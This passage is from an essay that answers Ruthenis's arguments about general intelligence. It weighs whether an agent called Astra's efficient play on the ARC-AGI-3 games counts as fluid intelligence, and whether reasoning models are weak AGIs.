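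Ruthenis warned in 2023 that success at a new game wouldn't prove much, because the game might be close to others the model already knew, and a good strategy might be a blend of the strategies for those games. The checks on similarity between the ARC-AGI-3 games make a simple blend unlikely. But he could reply that the model might have learned more general procedures, such as pressing every key to see what moves, and filled in the details for each game. Anyone who makes this reply has to explain where it stops applying, because people also explore new games with habits they learned elsewhere. If that doesn't count against their fluid intelligence, it shouldn't count against Astra's.

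He could instead say that training models to reason was the design advance he thought necessary, and that the new systems are weak AGIs. This would fit the evidence that fluid intelligence appeared only after models were trained this way. But he also suspected that the weak stage would be very short. Astra came nearly two years after o1, and in mid-2026 two leading models still couldn't produce an acceptable research paper. If the reasoning models are general intelligences, he was wrong about how short the weak stage would be. If they aren't, systems without general intelligence can learn unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people, and the planner is less necessary than he thought.

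The evidence doesn't rule out a hidden mechanism that a system either has or lacks. Astra's score rose very quickly, and ARC Prize noticed that the best models usually played about as efficiently as people once the models had grasped a game's rules. A sudden improvement within one game could come from a general planner or from finding the one rule the model was missing. The test Ruthenis considers conclusive, inventing a new field of science on demand, would not separate these explanations, since he expects only a strongly superhuman system to pass it. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, he set aside the experiments of 2023 because he thought they were on a different kind of system. To set aside the agents of 2026 for the same reason, he would need to name something that ordinary people and a system of the right kind can do but these agents can't.
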